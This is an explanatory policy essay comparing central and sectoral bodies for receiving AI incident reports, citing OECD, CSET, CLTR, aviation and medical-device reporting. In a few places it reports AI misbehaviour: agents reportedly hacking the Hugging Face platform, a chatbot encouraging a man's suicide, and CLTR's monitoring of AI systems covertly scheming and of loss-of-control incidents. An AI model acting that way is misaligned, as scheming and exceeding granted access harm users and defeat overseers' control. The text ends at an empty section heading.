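# Should AI incident reports go to one central body or to existing sectoral regulators?

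## What an AI incident report is and who can receive it

An AI incident report is an account of harm or near harm involving an AI system, sent to an office outside the organisation where it happened. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power have relied on similar reports for decades. A pilot or hospital reports a failure, and the office uses the report to prevent a repeat and sometimes to hold someone responsible. Most countries have not settled which office should receive AI incident reports. A bank's loan tool and a hospital's note-taking assistant can run on the same model, but different authorities oversee banks and hospitals.

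AI incident reports could go to a central body, meaning one public office that receives or collates reports from all sectors, or to existing sectoral regulators, each responsible for one field, such as medicines, finance or aviation, regardless of the technology used in it. The choice became an active dispute in the UK, which regulates AI mainly through its existing regulators, after the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, published a report on AI incidents in 2024. Many proposals combine the two options, and it is often hard to tell how far two proposals disagree without knowing exactly what the receiving office would do under each.

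### Incidents, near misses and hazards

A common starting point is the definition used by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) describes an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, to critical infrastructure, to human rights and other legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. Indirect harm includes cases where a person acts on a system's output, such as when a clerk stops a benefit payment because a system flagged the claimant.

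A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, as when a pharmacist catches the wrong dose that an AI tool proposed. Definitions of "hazard" differ. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines a hazard as a condition of the system, a flaw that may exist for years before anything happens, and counts near misses as incidents. The OECD defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, which includes near misses. Two offices using different definitions could therefore publish very different totals of "AI incidents" from the same events.

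Near misses matter because there are so many of them. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none, and another estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harm. If AI resembles medicine in this respect, an office that receives reports only of serious harm will learn about a small fraction of what goes wrong.

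*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) distinguishes three routes by which reports arrive. Under mandatory reporting, regulations require organisations to report certain events, usually to a government agency. Under voluntary reporting, an agency or professional body invites reports and gives guidance on making them. Under citizen reporting, the least formal route, members of the public, journalists and watchdog groups send in what they have seen. Dixon and Frase argue for using all three because voluntary schemes alone tend to bring in few reports, and mandatory schemes miss events that the drafters of the rule did not foresee.

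Consumers, though, usually report faulty products to companies rather than the government. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. Companies will probably hear of many AI failures before any public body does, whichever body a state chooses to receive reports.

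### What the receiving office does

"Reporting to a body" covers at least six tasks. Somebody has to receive and log the report, and somebody has to triage it by deciding whether it needs urgent action, a wider warning or nothing. If the harm is still spreading, somebody has to mount an emergency response, such as taking a tool offline. The remaining tasks are to investigate the cause, enforce the rules by ordering changes or imposing penalties, and publish lessons so that others can avoid the same failure.

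The criteria used to triage AI incidents determine which ones later recipients see. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure with eight criteria for deciding whether an incident calls for an international response, and applies it to ten cases. The procedure classified five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". One of the discarded cases was an alleged plot to make the poison ricin.

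In the United States, receiving incident reports, following them up and investigating incidents can be the work of different agencies. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center is a single point of contact for a wide range of accidents, but it passes each report to a sectoral regulator for follow-up, such as the rail regulator for railway accidents or the environmental regulator for ecological damage. In aviation, staff can send confidential safety reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which does, generally may not use those reports to punish anyone. A third agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents across several modes of transport and has no regulatory power. Whether that board seems central or sectoral depends on whether it is compared with aviation alone or with the whole economy.

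Such splits exist because learning from mistakes conflicts with punishing them. An office can learn from mistakes only if people admit them, and people admit fewer to an office that can fine them. Wei and Heim found that, for this reason, few systems serve both aims. A system's aim is the first of the seven dimensions they use to describe reporting systems. The table lists their options and notes what each means for the choice of recipient.

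| Dimension | Options | Bearing on who should receive reports |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning; accountability | Regulators suit accountability; offices without powers suit learning |
| Actors submitting and receiving | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | The only dimension that names the recipient |
| Type of incident | Safety; security; rights | Security reports often have a channel of their own |
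| Level of risk materialisation | Hazards; situations; near misses; harm events | Any recipient could take any level |
| Enforcement of reporting | Voluntary; mandatory | Regulators usually oversee mandatory reports |
| Anonymity of reporters | Open; confidential; anonymous | Matters most where the recipient can punish |
| Post-reporting actions | Information sharing; disclosure; audit; regulatory action | Audit and regulatory action need legal powers |

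Choosing a central body settles only part of one design choice. That body could take anonymous accounts of near misses from engineers and leave all mandatory reports of harm with regulators, or the reverse. One choice can affect another without determining it. For example, a recipient with the power to punish will struggle to get candid voluntary reports.

### Three arrangements and one fault

In a central arrangement, reports from every sector go to one office. ARI, a US advocacy group, has proposed a mild version of this, a national hub to which developers and others could voluntarily report incidents and hazards. In a sectoral arrangement, a hospital reports to the health regulator and a bank to the financial regulator, and nobody is required to share or compare reports across sectors. In a hybrid arrangement, sectoral regulators take reports to a common standard and pass them to a central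 body. Dixon and Frase use "hybrid" differently, for a mixture of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. Their term "federated", for agencies that each apply minimum rules from a single authority, is closer to the hybrid arrangement described here.

A hypothetical case shows who would learn what under each arrangement. A developer updates a general-purpose AI model, one that companies can build into products in many sectors. The new version sometimes reads day-first dates as month-first, so it reads 03/04 as 4 March instead of 3 April. Three products use the model. In a hospital, a tool that summarises patients' notes lists a monthly injection as overdue, although the patient had it three days ago. A nurse gives a second dose and the patient falls ill. A bank's loan assistant misdates old missed payments, placing them within the period the bank checks, and rejects people it should have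 accepted. A council's benefits system wrongly records some claimants' forms as late and stops their payments.

Suppose first that reports go to sectoral regulators. The health regulator hears about the injection, understands at once why a double dose is dangerous, and can get the tool off the wards within days. The financial regulator may hear about some odd loan refusals, but they look much like ordinary ones. Suppose also that no regulator covers the council's software, so claimants appeal one by one and staff correct each case by hand. Two regulators now know something about problems in two products, but no public body knows that the shared model is faulty. The developer might find the fault if all three vendors complain, but it could then fix the model quietly, and the regulators would never learn that the problems had the same cause.

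With a central body, all three reports go to the same office. Gomez and colleagues include a criterion under which the office assesses incidents as one cluster if they share a root cause within a set period, so that harms too small to matter individually can count together. The office could notice that three systems began misreading dates in the same week, and contact the developer. But it would be slower to deal with the problem on the ward, because its staff may not know the drug, the hospital's report waits in a queue with everyone else's, and the health regulator learns of it second-hand. The office also cannot order the tool's withdrawal unless the law gives it powers of its own. And the council still has to recognise a wrongly dated form as an AI incident before it can report it as one.

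In the hybrid version, the hospital still reports to the health regulator, which acts as fast as before and sends a copy to the central body. The central body matches that copy with the one from the financial regulator and warns both regulators and the council that the problem is in the model. The council's own cases are still missed unless the central body also takes reports directly from fields that no regulator covers. Each report is also handed over twice instead of once, and the central body can match the two reports only if both identify the underlying model. A hospital knows the name of the product it bought but may not know which model it uses.

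### What exists internationally

No public office yet does this matching worldwide. The closest equivalent is the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which relies on news articles. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it gets them from Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. A small language model discards groups that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then repeat these steps on the individual articles, and the system keeps the most common label. Another model writes the summary and fills in details such as severity and country. About 1,000 AI-related events enter this process each day, and the methodology gives the number that remain as about 10 in one place and 30 in another.

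The monitor finds only incidents that journalists have reported. In the hypothetical case, the injection might make a local paper, perhaps without any mention of AI, and the benefit letters almost certainly would not. The OECD acknowledges that its cases are probably a subset of the total. The system also collects coverage of an event for only four days, and later articles are likely to enter as a separate event, such as reports of an inquest that establishes the AI system's role a year afterwards. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the cases into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage over time, which measures press attention at least as much as harm.

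The AI Incident Database is older and relies more on people. Anyone can submit a press report, and editors, some of them volunteers, check it and file it with other reports of the same event. According to Dixon and Frase, the database held 2,813 reports on 547 incidents by September 2023. Its founder, Sean McGregor, hoped that companies and governments would keep their own collections and share them. Eight years after he began, McGregor (2026) concedes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that this has largely not happened.

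His explanation for the companies is legal risk. A claimant suing for damages has to establish harm, and courts can order a company to hand over its incident records, which are accounts of harm written by the people who understand it best. The worry grew more concrete in March 2026, when a US jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 further suits awaiting the result. Many companies do keep what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as bug reports and user complaints, which are not worded in terms of harm.

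If he is right, changing who receives the reports will not do much to bring in company records. Requiring companies to report might do more, and so might legal protection. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery. Either remedy would work with a central body or with a regulator.

### A common form

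A shared format could lower the stakes of the choice. If every office collects the same facts in the same fields, it matters less which one gets them first, since anyone with access can merge the files afterwards. The OECD's 2025 framework is the main attempt. Perset and colleagues began with 88 possible criteria from four existing schemes, the AI Incident Database among them, and kept 29. Seven are mandatory:

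- a title
- a description of the incident
- how the AI system relates to it
- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity
- type of harm

The name and version of the AI system are optional, as are the organisation that developed or deployed it, the date, the country, and whether the incident is linked to the underlying model. The hospital, the bank and the council could each complete every mandatory field without recording what their cases have in common. Even if the hospital filled in the system's name, it might give only the name of its product. Perset and colleagues do allow adopters of the framework to make more fields mandatory, and the model's name and version would be the obvious ones to add for tracing faults in general-purpose models.

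By late 2026, mainly standards bodies have taken up the OECD framework. ETSI, a European standards organisation, published specifications in March 2026 that include a record format derived from the OECD's. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) pairs this format with a decentralised directory, in which each organisation lists what incident data it holds and how others can access it, so nobody needs to keep a central file. An international standard, ISO/IEC 25870, is at the working-draft stage, with a target date of October 2027. The European Commission says it seeks to align incident reporting under the EU's AI Act with the OECD framework, which is a weaker commitment than adopting it. No national government appears to have adopted the 29 criteria as its own reporting form.

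Even a shared form can produce inconsistent data when many offices use it. Dixon and Frase describe how US states each adopted a common list of serious medical events in their own way, so researchers could not assemble a reliable national dataset. On security, the OECD's *When it comes to AI incidents, safety and security are not the same* points out that the framework has no fields for how an attacker exploited a weakness or how widely others know of it, both of which security teams need before they can decide what to make public.

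Garris notes in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* that the draft standard does not cover how to design or run a reporting system, who should own it, when an event becomes reportable, who has to report it, or to whom. A government that adopted the finished standard word for word would still have to make all of those decisions.

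## The case for one central body

In the June 2024 paper *AI incident reporting*, Shaffer Shane, a policy manager at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), argued that the UK government had no reliable way to find out how AI systems were failing. News outlets had recorded over 10,000 safety incidents in deployed systems since 2014, and Shaffer Shane wanted ministers to learn of new kinds of harm through a reporting system instead of from the press. The paper started the British dispute over central reporting, although it proposed less centralization than the word "central" suggests.

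### What CLTR asked for in 2024

UK policy leaves each regulator to deal with AI in its own field, which the government calls a "context-based approach". Shaffer Shane argued that incident reporting would support that policy in three ways. Reports would show the government how AI causes harm in practice, so that it could correct its rules. They would let it coordinate the response to a major incident, then find the root cause and share the lessons with other sectors. They would also give the government teams that assess AI risks early warning of larger harms. Those teams include the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models.

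Some regulators would collect some reports anyway. Shaffer Shane expected them to miss four kinds of incident:

- failures in highly capable general-purpose models, such as discrimination or agents that pursue the wrong goals
- failures in the government's own use of AI, such as wrongly stopped benefits or wrongly assessed exams
- misuse, for example in disinformation campaigns or the development of biological weapons
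- harm from AI companions, tutors and therapists, as when an AI system encouraged a Belgian man to end his life in 2023

The paper made three recommendations to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which then ran AI policy. The first was that the government should set up incident reporting for its own use of AI, perhaps by extending the existing standard under which public bodies publish details of their algorithmic tools. The second was that it should ask regulators and outside experts to confirm where the worst gaps are. The third was that the department should build the capacity to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, "possibly" with a pilot database that would start with the most urgent gap.

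That database "could eventually collect all reports from UK regulators". The department could collect those reports only if regulators kept receiving them, so the most centralised arrangement CLTR described is a form of hybrid reporting. A government could carry out all three recommendations without creating a new public body or taking any reports away from regulators. Press coverage made the idea sound more centralised. Computing's *UK needs system to record AI misuse and mistakes, says thinktank* described a "central hub" and quoted Shaffer Shane's warning that the lack of reporting was leaving the government "blind".

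### Harms outside every regulator's field

Sectoral regulators receive reports about their own sectors, but some AI products don't belong to one. The UK's medicines regulator, for example, oversees software that its maker intends for a medical purpose. A companion app sold as entertainment may give a suicidal user the same bad advice as a therapy app, yet fall outside the regulator's remit. Developers of general-purpose models are even harder to place, since they can supply hospitals, banks and councils without belonging to any of those sectors.

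This is a good reason to have an office for reports that fit nowhere else, but a weaker reason to send it the hospital's report too, because the health regulator already takes that one. A government could also close some of the gaps by widening an existing regulator's remit. Shaffer Shane's second recommendation, to check where the gaps are before building much, allows for that.

UK parliamentary committees have since taken up parts of the argument, although only some of their criticism concerns incidents. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) addresses them most directly, listing the lack of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. The committee points out that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator. Companies cooperate with it voluntarily, so they may not tell it when something goes wrong.

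In September the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the AI minister what reporting requirements applied after OpenAI agents hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, and whether he thought them adequate. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), makes no finding on either question.

Other critics are unhappy with sectoral oversight as a whole. The Joint Committee on Human Rights complains in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI", which leaves some people harmed and without redress. Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026) reports that the committee wants a new oversight body covering the entire AI supply chain. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* praises the sectoral approach as adaptable and grounded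 in context, but says many regulators are short of resources, powers and technical expertise.

A regulator without that expertise might well file an AI incident as an ordinary complaint. But neither the human rights committee nor the institute measured how many incidents regulators miss, and their criticisms support giving regulators more money and staff as much as they support sending reports to a new body. The business committee discussed incidents, but its point was that there is no duty to report them. Parliament could create that duty and still send the reports to any of several bodies.

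### Patterns across sectors, and two American designs

Even a well-staffed regulator sees only the part of a problem that falls within its own sector. In the hypothetical case of the misread dates, the health and financial regulators could each do their jobs properly without discovering that they were dealing with the same model. Two US proposals from 2024 try to make such patterns visible, and they centralise different things.

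Dixon and Frase, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), propose a federated model that would centralise the rules by setting common minimum requirements. Some reporting would be compulsory, and a new independent agency would look for the root causes of significant incidents. Dixon and Frase also want policymakers to explore an equivalent of the flight recorder, which might save a snapshot of a model's technical data when something fails. Mitchell (2025), in *Georgetown researchers recommend mandatory AI incident reporting to help manage risks*, describes a later CSET report that again urges mandatory reporting.

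*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), a proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists, recommends collecting AI incident reports centrally. Congress would create one voluntary national hub for companies, researchers, whistleblowers and the public, at a cost of $10–25 million a year. The form would require as little information as possible but accept as much as people wanted to give. People submitting reports could reveal their identity only to the hub's staff, and contributors might get earlier or fuller access to everyone else's reports. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (Robusto, 2025), written for ARI, restates the plan.

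| Task | Shaffer Shane | Dixon and Frase | Croxton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Regulators, with a possible central database later | Various agencies and other bodies, under common minimum rules | One voluntary national hub |
| Investigating | A government department | A new independent agency | Hub staff follow up credible reports |
| Enforcing | No new powers requested | Regulations make some reporting compulsory; the new agency recommends safety rules | Hub has no powers, but may share reports with enforcers |
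| Sharing lessons | Across sectors, after investigation | Comparable data and published recommendations | Public gets some data, contributors may get more |

Hospital data support Dixon and Frase's case for mandatory reporting. New York's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a voluntary national scheme received 176 reports from the state over a similar period. The comparison probably overstates the mandatory system's advantage, since the voluntary scheme was for events that caused death or serious harm, but this difference in definitions is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A voluntary AI hub might collect useful reports of near misses without giving a reliable count of serious harm.

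Croxton and colleagues rely on confidentiality to encourage reporting. They would put the hub at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) because it works closely with industry and enforces nothing, much as NASA runs aviation's confidential scheme as a neutral third party. But pilots can be frank with NASA because the aviation regulator has agreed to limit how it punishes them, and NIST cannot make that promise for other agencies. The hub's staff might share incidents with the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, both of which take companies to court. Croxton and colleagues suggest "steps" to minimise retribution against organisations that report voluntarily. Companies would probably want that protection written into law before they reported anything embarrassing.

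The dispute over lawsuits applies to mandatory schemes too. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer warns that disclosure mandates can backfire, expose companies to litigation and produce little useful information. He prefers a narrower system for critical incidents involving specific capabilities. A representative of the Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, replies in the same article that a well-designed system lowers the risk, because companies in court have to show that they acted reasonably. Prompt reporting may help a company show this, although the report is also a written account of the harm.

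Congress has not created the hub. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), a White House task force in October put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for AI labs to report incidents to federal officials. A single channel for labs would be narrower than either 2024 proposal because it would not cover hospitals or banks.

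Seeing a pattern requires comparable reports and someone with access to all of them. Both are possible when reports first arrive at different offices, so this argument supports central analysis more strongly than central intake. But separating the two adds delay and loses detail each time a report is handed over, which matters most when the harm is still spreading.

### Speed in an emergency

In its later work, CLTR concentrates on emergencies and asks for much more than it did in the 2024 paper. According to Gevao's summary in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, CLTR warned in its September 2025 report that the government lacked the powers to intervene in a crisis and that companies' voluntary commitments were "imperfect and fragile". CLTR wanted the UK's planned AI bill to make AI companies report serious incidents to the government. In a crisis, ministers would be able to demand information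 from the companies, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. CLTR also wanted the government and leading AI companies to rehearse regularly for such a crisis.

The reporting duty would fall on AI companies and cover serious incidents, so a hospital would still report an ordinary failure to the health regulator. Within that scope, the argument for one recipient is strong. A health regulator can withdraw a faulty product from hospitals, but if an AI agent is spreading damage through several industries at once, the quickest remedy may be to restrict the model itself, and that decision doesn't obviously belong to any sectoral regulator.

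*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) also calls for a legal mandate. The proposed regime would cover AI systems already in use and aim to counter national security threats, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or the loss of control of autonomous systems. US federal agencies already put speed first in handling cyber incidents. According to Dixon and Frase, they have one hour to alert the national cybersecurity agency, and the guidelines they follow moved root-cause analysis to the end of the process so that response teams would learn of incidents sooner.

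A central recipient does not guarantee speed, however. Dixon and Frase also list a US rule that gives banks 36 hours to notify their own federal regulator of a cyber incident, and a 2022 law that gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to notify the central agency. A government that wants early warning has to set a short deadline and staff the office that receives the reports, whether central or sectoral. The Future Society (2026), in its report on a 2025 roundtable in Athens, concludes that responders detect AI incidents too late and that response capacity "exists on paper only".

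Shaffer Shane has since argued, with Mylius and Hobbs in *Scheming in the wild* (2026), that formal reports may be too slow whoever receives them. They note that the EU's AI Act allows 2 to 15 days for reporting serious incidents, while an emergency team may need information within hours or minutes. They searched conversations that users had posted online for signs of scheming, meaning that an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. The AI Incident Database held only a small fraction of the cases they found, and they knew of no one monitoring such cases across all models.

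CLTR now runs this kind of search as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the AI Security Institute. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) puts the observatory's total for July 2026 at over 300, nearly double the figure for June. The observatory relies on posts on X, most of them by software developers, and Eastern Eye (2026) reports that the observatory's staff think they are undercounting. A nurse or a benefits clerk is much less likely than a developer to appear in such data.

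The observatory is a working example of monitoring across sectors, and a think tank built it without any legal powers. However, Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that public transcripts cannot establish how often a behaviour occurs, and they recommend checking them against developers' internal data and regulators' incident reports. A think tank can ask for those records, but only a public body could have the right to demand them.

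Ministers have acted on incident response before reporting. In October 2026, Narayan (2026) announced in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* a specialist capability for major incidents involving AI agents. When the business committee published its list of gaps a month later, developers still had no general duty to report incidents to this capability or to anyone else in the UK. Such a duty might be hard to enforce because, as the committee notes, companies in the US and China develop most of the advanced models, beyond the UK's jurisdiction.

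### The aviation precedent

Advocates of AI incident reporting often cite aviation, but the bodies that handle aviation reports and investigations differ from one another in ways that affect the comparison.

The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) investigates accidents and serious incidents involving aircraft. According to its *Air accident monthly bulletin June 2026* (2026), investigators in a full field investigation may go to the scene, interview witnesses, review documents and procedures, examine wreckage and analyse recorded data. The work can take months and ends in a published report. The branch aims to prevent further accidents and does not assign blame. A separate body, the Civil Aviation Authority, enforces the rules.

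In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does similar work across several modes of transport, using recorders in aircraft, cars and vessels. It promotes its recommendations to states, regulators and operators but cannot impose them. On the roads, for instance, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration holds the power to enforce safety standards.

NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports of unsafe events and hazardous situations that usually do not involve a crash. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics submit the reports, often about their own mistakes. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details before a report enters the database. The reports can show that the same confusion keeps occurring at the same airport, but they cannot be used to measure how often, because reporting is voluntary.

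Incident investigation should be kept apart from enforcement both to encourage candour and because the regulator may have helped cause the accident. If an accident follows from a rule that the regulator wrote or an aircraft that it approved, its staff are badly placed to say so. AI regulators could be in the same position after approving a medical tool that later injures patients. This supports having a separate investigator, such as the one Dixon and Frase propose, but it does not show that one investigator should serve every sector.

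The AAIB and NASA's system each serve a single industry. Their staff know aircraft and flight crews, which is much of why their findings are useful. The UK also created separate branches for marine and rail accidents instead of one for all transport. The precedent could therefore support an investigator for medical AI alongside the health regulator, and another for finance, at least as well as it supports a central body.

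Supporters of a central body can reply that aviation investigators are organised around a technology. Many airlines fly the same type of aircraft, and the AAIB can connect two failures of the same part even if the operators never speak to each other. For AI, the shared component is often the general-purpose model, so an office organised around models would have to work across hospitals, banks and councils. The NTSB is also evidence that one investigator can serve industries with different regulators, since recovering recorded data and tracing a fault take similar skills for trains and aircraft.

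This reply is convincing for faults in the model but less so for harms that depend on where people use it. AI specialists with access to the developer's logs could work out why a model misreads dates. They would need a clinician to judge how dangerous the second injection was, and someone who knows lending to spot the wrong refusals. The NTSB mostly investigates physical accidents. A central AI investigator would handle a wider range of harms, including injuries, loan refusals and stopped benefits, so it would have to borrow much of its expertise from the sectoral regulators.

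Aviation offers less support for a central emergency service. An investigation that takes months is too slow to contain an incident that spreads in hours, and the power to ground aircraft belongs to the aviation regulator, not to the AAIB or NASA.

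## The case for leaving reports with sectoral regulators

The strongest reason to send reports to sectoral regulators is that these regulators can act on them. A medicines regulator can have a faulty product withdrawn, and a financial regulator can restrict what a bank does. Both already have staff who take reports of failures and know the organisations that send them. A new central body would need legislation to get the same powers and years to build the same knowledge.

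### The UK government's argument since 2023

The British government made a version of this case in a March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It set out five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, and left existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. The government argued that the risk of an AI system depends on its use. A chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop needs different treatment from a similar one that helps with medical diagnosis, which a health regulator is better placed to oversee. The government wrote that a new AI regulator for all sectors would "introduce complexity and confusion" and would probably conflict with existing regulators.

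The white paper was about regulation in general, but its reasoning also applies to incident reports. It also discussed the burden on firms, which had complained of uncoordinated demands from different regulators. A hospital whose AI tool exposes patients' records may already have to tell the data protection regulator within 72 hours, as well as the authority that oversees its cyber security. A separate AI report would add another form during the same crisis, perhaps with a different definition of what counts as serious.

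Although the government ruled out a new central regulator, it planned in its white paper to set up "central functions" inside government, including monitoring the whole framework and assessing risks that cut across sectors. It kept those functions in its February 2024 consultation response and promised £10 million to help regulators build their AI expertise. A central team that assesses risks across sectors needs evidence, and regulators' incident reports would be an obvious source, so central collation of reports could fit within the government's approach.

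Banks are among the clearest defenders of the sectoral approach. UK Finance (2025), their trade body, argues that financial regulators have shown how existing rules can accommodate AI, and that in principle AI agents do "not need to be treated differently". It also concedes that nobody wrote those rules with agents in mind, which leaves liability and human oversight unclear, and it wants regulators to work through these problems with industry. This is an argument against a second rulebook for banks, but it gives much less reason to object to the financial regulator sending another office copies of its reports.

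Gailmard, Spence and colleagues make a similar argument for the United States in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*. They point out that the regulators for medical products, consumer protection and road safety already hold recall or enforcement powers that cover AI products. They think these regulators often lack information rather than authority. Companies' existing disclosures are fragmented, and the agencies are short of staff. They propose making reporting compulsory for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary for lesser ones, since a broad or vague duty could overwhelm an agency with poor reports.

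Defenders of sectoral regulation mostly oppose a new regulator or a duplicate set of rules, and nearly all their arguments are compatible with central analysis of the reports. But their case depends on regulators receiving reports good enough to act on. Medicine is the best field for checking whether they do, because its regulators have collected reports about devices for decades and hundreds of AI medical products are already on the market.

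### How a report reaches a medical regulator

In the UK, a nurse, doctor or patient can report to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) through the Yellow Card scheme, which began in 1964 for side effects of medicines and now also takes reports about devices. Manufacturers have a separate legal duty, known as vigilance, to report serious incidents to the MHRA through an online portal.

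Suppose the nurse in the case of the misread dates files a Yellow Card report about the second injection. The MHRA logs and assesses it, and would normally contact the manufacturer of the note-taking tool. The manufacturer has to investigate. If the event meets the legal test for a serious incident, the manufacturer must also submit an initial report and then a final one with its findings. It may then correct the software and send a safety notice to every hospital that uses it. If the manufacturer does too little, the MHRA can issue its own alert or restrict the product. The nurse can report the event without knowing which general-purpose model the tool runs on, because the manufacturer should know that.

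The US system puts more duties on hospitals. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes most of the resulting reports in its Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database.

| Who reports | Great Britain, to the MHRA | United States, to the FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Must report serious incidents within 15 days; 10 days for a death or an unanticipated serious decline in health; 2 days for a serious public health threat | Must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions within 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm |
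| Hospital | Yellow Card report | Must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within 10 working days |
| Clinician or patient | Voluntary Yellow Card report | Voluntary report through the FDA's MedWatch scheme |

Both systems cover some faults that injured nobody. A US manufacturer must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. The British definition of a serious incident includes events that might have led to serious harm, and manufacturers must also report a significant rise in lesser incidents. In principle, then, a sectoral regulator can learn of near misses without any new AI law. The EU's AI Act likewise leaves most reporting about AI medical devices to the medical device rules.

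### What researchers found in the US reports

Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *More than algorithms*, analysed 266 events reported to MAUDE between 2015 and October 2021 that involved approved machine-learning devices. They sorted each event by its consequences and by whether the problem lay in the device or its use. Only 16% involved actual harm. Another 66% were hazards that could have caused harm, and 4% were near misses caught in time. The duty to report malfunctions evidently brings in reports of faults before they hurt anyone.

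The causes of these events also support sectoral reporting. Problems with input data contributed to 82% of the events, as when a scanner supplies a poor image to software that works as intended. Problems with how people used the devices made up 7% of events but were about four times as likely to cause harm. An investigator can't understand either kind of problem without knowing how a clinic takes its images and what its staff do with the results. An AI specialist who looked only at the model would miss much of this.

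Later studies are less encouraging. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, reviewed 429 reports to the FDA about AI-enabled devices to see whether such reports could support a national AI safety programme. They judged 108 of them (about 25%) to be potentially related to AI. Another 148 (34.5%) contained too little information to tell, even though the devices were known to contain AI.

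*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined reports on a much larger group of products, roughly 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised between 2010 and 2023. It concluded that the reporting system was insufficient for assessing whether such devices are safe and effective, partly because data was missing. The more basic objection is that the FDA designed its reports to record a particular device failing on a particular occasion, whereas an AI device can get worse without any such occasion. For example, software trained on one hospital's patients may become less accurate as the patients change, while each error looks like bad luck.

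Some AI failures are hard to catch through better compliance with reporting rules. If a diagnostic tool is known to miss one tumour in ten, a single miss is not a malfunction, and the manufacturer can reasonably say that the product performed as described. Missing two in ten would be a serious fault, but an incident report cannot show that change. Someone has to compare the tool's results with later diagnoses across many patients. Regulators would need regular performance data from hospitals or manufacturers to do this, and so would a central incident body.

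Even with many reports, it is hard to tell whether AI caused a problem. In February 2026 Reuters described a navigation system for sinus surgery whose maker had added AI in 2021. The FDA had received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries before the change and at least 100 afterwards. Reporting systems are meant to reveal increases like this, but the reports were unconfirmed and did not establish that the AI was responsible. The increase could also reflect a larger number of operations, and MAUDE, the FDA's database of device reports, does not record how often people use a device.

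Moving these reports to a central body would improve few of them. If a hospital omits the software version from its report, the central body will not have it either. Requiring the version on existing forms would cost less than moving the reports.

### Chatbots that are not medical devices

General chatbots, like companion apps sold as entertainment, usually fall outside the medical device rules because their developers make no medical claims for them. This holds even if millions of people ask the chatbots about their symptoms. Regulators can look past a disclaimer when a company's marketing suggests a medical use, but many chatbots really are general products.

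This stops the reporting process near its start. Suppose a chatbot tells a man with chest pain to wait until morning, and he dies. His family could send the MHRA a Yellow Card report, but there would be no device manufacturer with a duty to investigate and reply. The developer may have the conversation, the model's version and thousands of similar conversations, but no vigilance duty to report any of them. The same problem arises when a doctor pastes notes into a general chatbot at work, and in that case the hospital may not even know it happened.

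General chatbots that in practice give medical advice fall outside the health regulator's remit. Parliament could extend that remit to cover them, or make hospitals responsible for every AI tool their staff use. Extending the remit would give a medicines regulator the added job of regulating general-purpose models, and a financial regulator could claim the same models on the same grounds. Making hospitals responsible would not help the man using a chatbot at home. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience was worried about this gap, and medical reporting supports that part of its case better than its supporters' broader complaints about regulators do.

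### Cars and banks

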